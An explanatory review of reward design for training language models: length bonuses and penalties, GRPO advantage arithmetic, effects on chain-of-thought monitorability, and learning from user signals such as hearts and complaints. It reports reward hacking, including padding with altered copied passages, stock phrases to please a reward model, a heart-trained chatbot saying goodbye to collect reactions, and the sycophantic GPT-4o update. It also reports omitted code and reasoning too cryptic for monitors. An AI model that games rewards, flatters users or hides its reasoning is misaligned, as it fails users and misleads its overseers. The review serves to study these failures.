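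The simplest length reward was a bonus that kept growing with length, and the model responded by producing repetitive nonsense until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The next version set a target length and subtracted points for every token an answer fell short. This brought the length close to the target, but the model filled the space with coherent text that didn't help solve the task, and then guessed.

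In the version they recommend, the model earns a length bonus only if its answer is correct and shorter than the target:

- correct and below the target: 1 + 0.0002 × L
- correct and at or above the target of 1,000 tokens: 1
- wrong: 0

The table shows macro-F1 scores for the query check and for judging whether a film or series suits a request. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for the "yes" cases and another for the "no" cases, then averages the two. A perfect judge scores 1.

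| Reward | Query check | Title check |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.805, 300 tokens | 0.539, 280 tokens |
| Correct label only | 0.749, 170 tokens | 0.519, 150 tokens |
| Plain length bonus | 0.210, 8,192 tokens | 0.185, 8,192 tokens |
| Penalty for falling short of the target | 0.760, 990 tokens | 0.525, 950 tokens |
| Bonus only for correct answers | 0.851, 980 tokens | 0.572, 960 tokens |

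The last two rewards led to answers of nearly the same length, so length alone does not explain the better scores in the bottom row. One likely reason is that GRPO compares answers to the same query. If all eight answers are wrong, the penalty for falling short still makes the longer ones score higher, so the model learns to write filler on questions it can't answer. Under the conditional bonus, all eight score zero, so the group has no effect on training.

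If all eight responses are correct, the conditional bonus still favours the longest one below the target, so a model that could answer correctly in fewer tokens can get a higher reward by padding. Padding also raises the average reward for guessing. On a question where a guess is right half the time, 999 tokens of filler followed by a guess score 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.53 for 300 tokens. Dong and colleagues did not study whether the model's final answers depended on its reasoning. The higher scores suggest that some of the extra tokens helped, but not that all of them did.

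Making the bonus depend on correctness would not have been enough to control length without the target. In the run where Yeo and colleagues saw explosive growth, a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned between 0 and 10 points, rising with length. There was no target, so a longer correct answer always earned more. The Netflix bonus is at most 0.2 points and stops at 1,000 tokens, where the formula as printed removes it entirely. A correct answer of 999 tokens earns 1.20 and one of 1,000 tokens earns 1.00, which may be why the average settled slightly below the target.

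### Combining length with learned preferences

When there is no correct answer to check, as with an essay, a length reward has to be combined with a judgement of quality. The simplest way to combine rewards is to add them. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about charts. The model gets one point for the right format, one for a correct answer, and one for a length between two thresholds, with further rewards for intermediate steps. On these three rewards alone, a wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, the same as a correct answer with the right format but the wrong length.

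Because each of these rewards is either 0 or 1, developers can at least see how they are trading one off against another. A learned reward model's scores have no such natural scale. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) faced this problem when it used three rewards to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write texts thousands of words long.

To set the length reward, another model reads the request and predicts a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range scores 1. A shorter answer scores its length divided by the lower end of the range, so 1,350 words would score 0.5. Above the range, the score falls steadily and reaches 0 at the maximum length.

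The writing reward comes from a reward model fitted to human preference data. The format reward checks that the answer has the required structure. It also penalises repetition, because a model can easily reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

A plain sum can go wrong. Suppose a model writes four answers to a request for a guide to clearing ice from roads, and a simple length reward gives each answer one point per 100 words.

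| Answer | Words | Length reward | Writing score | Format reward | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| B | 600 | 6 | 1.0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| C | 800 | 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 9.4 |
| D | 1,200 | 12 | 0.0 | 0 | 12.0 |

The sum ranks all four answers by length, so D comes first, although it is the worst written and has the wrong format. Length dominates because its rewards have a standard deviation of 3.6, ten times that of the writing scores. If we measured length in thousands of words instead, the length rewards would run from 0.2 to 1.2 and B would win, even though the choice of unit should not affect which answer training reinforces.

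Wu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward within the group before they combine them:

final advantage = (length advantage + writing advantage + format advantage) / 3

Each advantage comes from GRPO's usual calculation, applied to one reward at a time. For the four answers, this gives:

| Answer | Length | Writing | Format | Average of the three | Advantage from the plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
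| A | −1.39 | 0.28 | 0.58 | −0.18 | −1.53 |
| B | −0.28 | 1.39 | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| D | 1.39 | −1.39 | −1.73 | −0.58 | 1.23 |

Now training reinforces B most strongly and discourages D. The result would be the same if we measured length in words, hundreds of words or pages.

The drawback of normalising each reward separately is that GRPO then magnifies small differences in each one. If three answers fell within the desired length range and the fourth missed it by a few words, the length reward would count as heavily as if the fourth were far too short. *Chart-RVR* avoids this by dividing by the group's standard deviation only when that deviation is greater than 1.

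Wu and colleagues tested the model on 100 writing requests and calculated Elo ratings, which summarise how often a model wins comparisons. Training with the combined reward raised the rating of a version that wrote its answers directly from about 200 to over 600. Versions that planned before writing did better, and the final model, which also had extra pretraining on books and reports, reached 1,447, compared with 1,343 for DeepSeek-R1.

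The judge in these tests was Qwen2.5-72B, from which Wu and colleagues also built their writing reward model, so the judge and the reward model may share preferences. But GPT-4.1 also favoured the final model, giving it a win rate of at least 62% against each of six strong models, and human raters preferred it to the two rivals they compared it with, though by a smaller margin. None of these tests compares the normalised average with a plain sum, so only the arithmetic supports normalising.

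The combined reward did not prevent reward hacking. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes reached the required length by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages, which got past their checks for repeated sentences and phrases. It also exploited the writing reward model by using stock openings such as "Early morning" and sophisticated terms that added no meaning. Stronger checks reduced these patterns but did not eliminate them.

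### What each design prevents

Developers can combine a length reward with other signals in several ways, which solve different problems. They can add the signals together, count length only when an answer passes a check (a gate), set a target or cap for length, or average normalised rewards.

| Design | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | A long wrong answer outscoring a short correct one, if the largest bonus is smaller than the reward for correctness | Running to the limit on hard problems, and one reward outweighing the rest because of its scale |
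| Gate | Earning points for length with an answer that fails the check | Padding an answer that passes, including a lucky guess |
| Target or cap | Unlimited growth | Filler up to the target, and, with a strict target, penalties for answers that need more room |
| Normalised average | One reward dominating because of its units | Trivial differences counting as much as large ones |

The experiments suggest that a gate and a target work best together. The Netflix model had a target but no gate, and it wrote filler. Yeo and colleagues' models, which had a gate but no target, wrote longer and longer answers. Normalising can be added to either, and matters most when one of the rewards is a learned score. A gate's effect also depends on what it checks. A format check is easy to run and needs no answer key, but once the model has learned the format, almost any answer can pass and the check no longer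 restrains padding.

None of the four methods measures whether the extra words are useful. If a correct solution is much shorter than the target, repeating one of its steps raises its length reward. Only a separate signal can offset this, such as a repetition penalty or a reward model that marks down padding. The altered passages in *LongWriter-Zero* show that a policy can also evade those signals.

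## What happens when models are rewarded for being brief?

Training on correctness alone made reasoning models write more and more, so developers often add a penalty for length. Each extra token uses computing power and makes the user wait longer, and some tokens are wasted. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, cite a finding that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?", retracing the same steps. Harder questions also produce waste. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split models' reasoning into chunks and measured how much each chunk raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Most chunks made little or no difference, and only 4% produced a large gain.

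### A price on every token

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write the basic penalty as

- correct answer: 1 − gamma × length
- wrong answer: 0

If the length penalty, gamma, is 0.0001 per token, a correct 500-token solution to an easy problem gets a reward of 0.95, and a correct 8,000-token solution to a hard one gets 0.20. Any correct solution longer than 10,000 tokens gets a lower reward than a wrong answer.

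GRPO only compares answers to the same problem, so it never compares these two solutions with each other. It compares the solution to the hard problem with quick guesses at that problem. If a 500-token guess is right a quarter of the time, its average reward is 0.24, which is more than the 0.20 for working the problem out, even if the long method is right every time. The penalty therefore rewards answering too early on the problems that need the most work.

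### Two faults and a correction

Peng and colleagues identify two faults in this design. One is that wrong answers distort the standard by which training judges length. If p is the share of answers in the group that are correct, a correct answer's advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

(1 − p) − gamma × (length − p × average length of the correct answers)

If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, at 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their average length is 5,000 tokens, but the formula compares each of them with a quarter of that, 1,250. The 4,000-token answer therefore loses 0.275 points for being too long, even though it is the shorter of the two, and its advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.475.

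This matters less in GRPO than the derivation suggests. The wrong answers lower both correct answers' advantages equally, so the gap between the two stays at 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation then brings their average advantage to 1.69, close to the 1.73 they would get with no length penalty. But the division also widens the gap to 0.9, which strongly pushes the model to be brief on a problem it usually gets wrong.

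The other fault is that gamma is the same for every problem. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and is too weak to remove repetition on easy ones.

Their correction, called DDCA, calculates separate advantages for correctness and length:

1. The correctness advantage is the answer's score (1 or 0) minus the average score of the other answers.
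2. For each correct answer, the method measures how many standard deviations its length lies above or below the mean for correct answers. A sigmoid function turns this into a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for longer answers.
3. The length advantage is this number minus the average for the other correct answers, multiplied by p. Wrong answers get zero.
4. The total is the correctness advantage minus a coefficient times the length advantage.

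With a coefficient of 0.2, the two correct answers in the example get 0.88 and 0.83, so correctness matters far more than length. If all eight answers were correct, their correctness advantages would be zero and the whole signal would come from length, even if the answers differed only slightly in length.

The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems. One had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other, DeepScaleR, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy and average token count on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on AIME 2025.

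| Training | R1-distilled, GSM8K | R1-distilled, AIME | DeepScaleR, GSM8K | DeepScaleR, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 |
| No length penalty | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 87.2%, 1,424 | 30.8%, 7,994 |
| Linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 86.9%, 672 | 29.8%, 6,109 |

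The linear penalty did the most damage on easy problems, where the theory predicted it would be too weak. This is probably because nearly every answer to an easy problem is correct, so only length distinguishes them. DDCA avoided this collapse. Across four test sets, the distilled model used 19% fewer tokens when trained with DDCA than when trained without a penalty, and DeepScaleR used 26% fewer. Average accuracy changed by less than half a point.

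The AIME results are much less certain, because one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. When the researchers removed the scaling by p, the distilled model's AIME accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, a difference of between one and two problems, while its MATH500 accuracy hardly changed. When they let wrong answers back into the length comparison, AIME answers grew from 9,616 tokens to 11,111. That supports leaving wrong answers out, but not the stated reason, because a penalty that was too harsh on correct answers should have made them shorter.

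### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

Xiang and colleagues had earlier built difficulty directly into the penalty. Their Adaptive Length Penalty samples K answers to each problem, calculates the share that are correct, and sets

reward = correctness − beta × length × max(solve rate, 1/K)

Here beta is the strength of the length penalty, not the KL coefficient. A problem that the model always solves gets the full penalty per token, and one that it solves one time in 16 gets a sixteenth of it. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, whereas the cosine reward gave wrong answers a higher reward for being longer.

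The method cut DeepScaleR's output by about half. The trained model used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times as many for the original model.

It is unclear how much of this came from the solve rate. The main experiments used a beta of 0.0000001, so a 10,000-token answer lost at most 0.001 points. That penalty is negligible in a group with both correct and incorrect answers, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the penalty when every answer is correct. A fixed penalty would therefore also act mainly on easy problems. When every answer is wrong, the same division cancels the discount for difficulty, and this strongly pushes the model to write less on problems it has never solved. A rival model trained with a fixed penalty on correct answers had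 a ratio of 4.57, not far below 5.35, although its training differed in other ways.

The accuracy results also need careful reading because the tests stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, DeepScaleR's accuracy on MATH-500 went from 81% to 80% as its answers shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646. Its accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 rose from 22% to 24%. But the original model averaged 3,906 tokens on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its answers. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Peng and colleagues measured the original model at 90.1% on MATH-500 and 31.1% on AIME 2025. The adaptive penalty helps under a tight token limit, but these tests can't show whether it lowers accuracy when the original model has room to finish.

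### Penalising the steps that contribute least

A penalty on the whole answer treats a decisive step and a third recalculation alike. Li and colleagues' method, SWAP, puts most of the penalty on the parts that seem to contribute least:

1. Cut the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens, up to a maximum of 25 chunks.
2. After each chunk, compute the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The chunk's gain is the change since the previous chunk.
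3. Take the median length of the group's correct answers as the target. An answer that exceeds the target by 40% gets a total penalty of 0.4.
4. Divide this penalty among the chunks in proportion to exp(−gain/temperature), so that chunks with small gains take most of it.
5. Reward each chunk for any progress beyond the best earlier point, and subtract its share of the penalty. These rewards count only if the final answer is correct.

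Suppose an answer has four chunks, and the second produces a gain of 2 while the others produce none. At a temperature of 1, the second chunk loses 0.017 points and each of the others loses 0.128.

Li and colleagues tested several versions on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, using six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
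| None (before training) | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Correctness, with a penalty on the whole answer | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Correctness and progress, no penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Correctness and progress, penalty spread evenly | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Correctness and progress, penalty on low-gain chunks | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from rewarding progress. Placing the length penalty on low-gain chunks cut token use by a further 21% compared with spreading it evenly, without lowering accuracy. On the larger Qwen3-14B, SWAP scored 77.6% with 4,324 tokens, while GRPO without a length penalty scored 77.4% with 6,975.

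To check that the gains identify useful steps, the researchers deleted single chunks from 570 correct solutions and let the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points after they deleted a high-gain chunk, 5.5 after a random one and 1.3 after a low-gain one. This is good evidence for the measure, but only on solutions that were going well. In a separate test, when the model had less than a 25% chance of success, adding a low-gain chunk still raised that chance by 14 points. A check that finds no mistake also produces little gain, so SWAP treats it as waste, though checking might catch an error on another problem.

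### Penalties in released models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI was an early user of length penalties. Its 2025 report, *Kimi k1.5*, describes a length reward that favours shorter correct answers over longer ones. The company added it because reinforcement learning was making responses too long.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a newer Moonshot model whose training alternated between phases with a token budget and phases without one. A model trained only under a tight budget may become unable to make use of more tokens when it has them, and the alternation is meant to prevent this. K2.5 can also hand work to several copies of a model at once, and for those tasks Moonshot limits delay instead of total work. If the main model takes one step to start three helpers, which then take 10, 12 and 20 steps in parallel, the count is 21 instead of 43 because only the slowest helper's steps are added.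 This limit shortens the user's wait but does little to reduce total computation.

Some developers penalise particular words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that grows with the number of reflection words in an answer. The penalty applies to the version of the model that answers directly, and reasoning-mode answers to mathematics and reasoning tasks are exempt. Near the end of training, answers to mathematics problems averaged 0.6 reflection words with the penalty and 7.3 without it. A model could presumably avoid the penalty by expressing the same doubts in other words. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead sets penalties according to the function of each chunk of reasoning.

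### What gets lost

Rewarding brevity can raise a model's reward while making the model worse. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty of 0.005 per token, whether or not its answer was correct. After 50 steps of GRPO, its average GSM8K answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward, accuracy minus the penalty, still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the shorter answers reduced the penalty by 0.245 while the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.183.

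Milder penalties can remove useful habits without such a visible loss. Xiang and colleagues counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training. Answers fell to 49% of their earlier length, but phrases such as "verify" and "check" fell to 34% of their earlier number, and signs of backtracking, such as "wait", fell to 38%, so the model checked its work less often even relative to the length of its answers. Whether this matters depends on how many of the missing checks would have caught a mistake, which the phrase counts don't measure.

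*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, gives clearer examples from experiments in early 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers, then tested it on other tasks. One was to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained a single error. The original model usually went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. The trained model was right in 84 of 100, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once and reported no mistakes. The difference in accuracy is probably real, but the samples are too small to be certain. Telling the trained model to work step by step restored the old method, so training had changed its choice of method, not its ability.

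In another task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the full result. The most heavily compressed version often stopped copying partway through. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, it completed the task. They describe the earlier omissions as leaving out only the tedious part, but a user who needed working code would still have received a broken file.

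Shortening a model's reasoning does not always reduce accuracy, since very long reasoning can also go wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several length-control methods and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in both mathematics and coding. But the model's most common answer to a problem kept getting more accurate with length, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or declined. A developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore want longer reasoning than one who samples only one. As a safeguard, *Short-RL*, a method covered in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), switches off the length penalty when accuracy in a training batch drops.

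### Is shortened reasoning harder to follow?

Developers have another reason to care about what a length penalty removes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. There is little direct evidence on whether people find shortened reasoning harder to read. Most available measurements address the related question of whether the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and they often use another model as the reader.

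Feron and a co-author measured this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. Among the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. This share rose in all three models as the penalty shortened the reasoning. With the strongest penalty on Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the rise remained after they allowed for the change in length, and they have no convincing explanation for it.

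An earlier paper by Arora and Zanette found the opposite. It searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it counted any mention of the hint, even one the model then dismissed. Feron and the co-author largely reproduced the earlier figures when they used that method. The stricter count is a better test of whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. But any mention can alert a reader to the hint, so the earlier result still describes a loss. And in the coding task, a judge model that read the reasoning found no sign of the decision to leave code out.

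Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal more. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer reasoning during training may limit improvements in monitorability, even when performance rises.

The effect probably depends on whether the model can satisfy the length penalty and still write out the necessary steps. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, trained models at Google DeepMind to track a series of coin flips. When a length penalty conflicted with writing out the necessary steps, the model used abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. The reasoning stayed readable under penalties that the model could satisfy while still describing its work.

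## Can users' behaviour stand in for annotators' judgements?

Unlike a program that counts tokens, users can tell whether they needed those tokens. This partly affects whether they reply or leave, how much they write, and whether they complain, say thanks or tap a heart. Developers can collect these signals at almost no cost from the people who use the model. But people also do these things for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer.

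### Predicting the user's next message

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, made an early and unusually close comparison of such signals. They used the public's conversations with BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot from Meta, which contain 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from users. Their method has three steps:

1. Label each of the bot's messages good or bad according to what the user did next. Under the simplest rule, a message is good if the user replied at all. Other rules require a reply of at least 20 words, or a joyful reply of at least 5 words.
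2. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the conversation up to and including the bot's message.
3. Sample 20 candidate answers from BlenderBot and send the one that the classifier scores highest.

This is best-of-N with N = 20. For each signal, crowd workers then compared up to 200 of the selected answers with ordinary BlenderBot answers. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

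| What the signal rewards | Lead | Controversial answers | Unfriendly answers | Change in length of the bot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Any reply from the user | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | +3% |
| A user reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 points | 19.0% | 9.5% | +23% |
| A user reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% | +11% |
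| A joyful user reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% | −2% |

The lengths in the first column are those of the user's reply, not the model's answer, so a chatbot can't earn this reward just by padding its own text. But a long reply isn't always a good sign, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a tirade. For example, a clear explanation of road salt might get a one-word "thanks", while a wrong one might get a 60-word correction.

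Rewarding the bot for getting any reply brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that controversial messages provoke users into replying once more. The signal may also have been too easy to satisfy, since the classifier already gave ordinary BlenderBot answers an average score of 0.957 out of 1. Most of the signals also made the bot seek information more often, which is another way to get a reply. Ordinary BlenderBot did this in 32.5% of its messages, compared with 60% under one of the sentiment-based signals.

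The differences in behaviour are less certain than they look in the table, because each percentage comes from 200 answers that GPT-3.5 classified. The drop in controversial answers from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise to 24.5% is a little under two standard errors, and the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is about one. Fewer controversial answers may not always be better, since a bot rewarded for joyful replies might avoid serious subjects.

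Any sensible rule for choosing among 20 candidates would probably have produced some of the 12-point lead. Picking the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability gave a 3-point lead. The 20-word signal beat that method by 7.5 points in a direct comparison.

A third measure is the length of the whole conversation. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people vote on a chatbot's individual messages and found that upvoted messages were not associated with longer conversations. This is consistent with the failure of the reward for any reply. Someone confused about why salt melts ice has reason to keep talking only until they understand it.

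Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate bot on each of several signals. They concluded that votes were too sparse to train on well and that signals in users' text, such as positive sentiment, were more practical. The quality ratings people gave the bots only weakly support this. On a seven-point scale, people rated the bot trained on user sentiment 2.60 and the one trained on votes 2.53, with margins of about 0.5. They rated the bot without reinforcement learning 2.65.

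### Rewarding hearts

Meta later used heart reactions as a reward for training the model itself. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to leave a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that the team chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. Users who left hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

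The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart, then checked its predictions against live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The correlation between the predicted scores and the changes in how often users gave hearts was 0.95. This is strong evidence for such signals, because developers can use them to estimate how users will react to a model before releasing it. But the team had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, so we can't tell from the correlation whether the predictions stay accurate when a policy optimises for them.

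The researchers next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward and 0.3 for a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
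| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%. Even the larger increase amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million messages, so it doesn't show what the other users thought.

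The paper reports the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores matter. A gap of 0.25 points gives the higher-scoring answer about a 56% chance of winning a comparison. That is a real loss of helpfulness, though smaller than "16%" makes it seem.

Training on hearts made the model more cheerful but left the length of its answers within 2% of the baseline. The researchers had checked beforehand and found a correlation of only 0.10 between their reward model's scores and answer length, so there was little reward for padding. The largest increases in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

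### Why did farewells earn hearts?

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. The reward model therefore learned that farewells predict hearts, which was true in that data. The users in those conversations were usually already leaving, and probably satisfied, but a policy can produce a farewell whether or not the user is satisfied.

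Training on hearts rewarded the model for ending conversations, even though the team had chosen the signal partly because it correlated with users returning. When one user greeted the chatbot, a version trained on hearts replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

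The training set-up may have made this easier. Each of the three rewards had its own prompts, so no helpfulness score penalised an early goodbye on the prompts for the hearts reward. Only the KL penalty and whatever the model had learned from the other prompts limited the behaviour.

The researchers propose using helpfulness as a constraint, so that training would reward predicted hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high. Suppose a user says hello, and the policy's two candidate answers get these imaginary scores:

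| Candidate | Helpfulness | Predicted chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user and offers help | 1.4 | 2% |
| Says goodbye and sends love | 0.3 | 5% |

If the reward counts only hearts, the goodbye ranks first. If answers also had to score at least 1.0 for helpfulness, the goodbye would be excluded and the greeting would rank first. The constraint would presumably still allow a goodbye after a user has said good night, since it would then score well for helpfulness. It would also allow flattery that the helpfulness model scored highly. The researchers left such a constraint for future work.

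### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months before Meta published its study, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

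This update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Like hearts, these ratings came only from users who chose to react, and they usually concerned a single answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this reward and the update's other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

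The OpenAI case is clearer evidence about testing. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the model. Its live tests measure thumbs ratings, users' choices between answers and patterns of use. When thumbs ratings are also part of the reward, good ratings in a live test are not an independent check, because a model that has learned to please raters will pass the test.

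OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

Users may not want in the long run what pleases them in the moment. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports on people who use chatbots for emotional support, several of whom described theirs as a yes-man. One participant wished that the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more". Participants who recognised the flattery were still drawn to it, so they might well have rated the chatbot favourably at the time. These accounts can't show whether training on user feedback made the chatbots agreeable, but they give a reason to doubt that users' immediate approval measures how much they benefit.

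### What does silence mean?

Ratings of single answers can train a reward model nearly as well as comparisons can. Meta's researchers tested this by taking public preference pairs, keeping only one answer from each and labelling it good or bad. The resulting reward model was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. However, every answer in that test had a genuine label. In the heart data, a message without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it.

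Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a formula. Suppose the signal is whether a user copies an answer. Then, for a given answer,

P(copy) = P(user is satisfied) × P(user is inclined to act)

If 60% of users like a factual answer about road salt and half of them copy it, the copying rate is 30%. If 80% like a friendly chat about winter but only 5% of them copy anything, the rate is 4%. A reward model that treats not copying as dislike would score the factual answer far higher, although fewer people liked it. Among users who did not copy the factual answer, 43% liked it, and among those who did not copy anything from the chat, 79% liked it.

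ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate users' satisfaction and another their inclination to act, then uses both to estimate how likely it is that each silent user was satisfied. Compared with treating silence as dislike, this raised the share of variance in the true labels explained by the reward model on three datasets, from 12% to 31%, from 15% to 52% and from 55% to 79%.

The researchers simulated the users in these tests, though, by taking datasets with known ratings and hiding some of the positive ones. Real logs are harder to correct, because a copying rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and half of them copied the response, or that 30% were satisfied and all of them copied it. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these probabilities are correct, but the copying rate alone is not enough to check those estimates.

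The formula also helps to explain the farewells. If people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends, saying goodbye can make satisfied users more likely to leave one without increasing the number of satisfied users.

### Learning from complaints

Users' written replies are more informative than whether they react. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) started from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests. The researchers used a language model to sort follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, looked for further signs of approval in the unclear cases, and discarded the rest. This left 186,000 answers with a rating from 1 to 4.

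An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these ratings scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer despite misleading style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about answers that are long but wrong, which would teach a reward model not to reward length. They did not test this explanation directly. On RewardBench, a broader test, their model scored 86.0%, while the best conventional one scored 95.1%.

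The variety of users, which a small team of annotators can't provide, also helped. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people were consistently better.

But users also complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. The researchers found and corrected 572 such ratings, about 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, a smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. However, its accuracy at preferring the helpful answer when a request was harmless fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections therefore made the model more favourable to refusals in general, as well as better at recognising justified ones.

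Meta had a similar problem with a reward model trained on users' heart reactions. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Engagement as the goal

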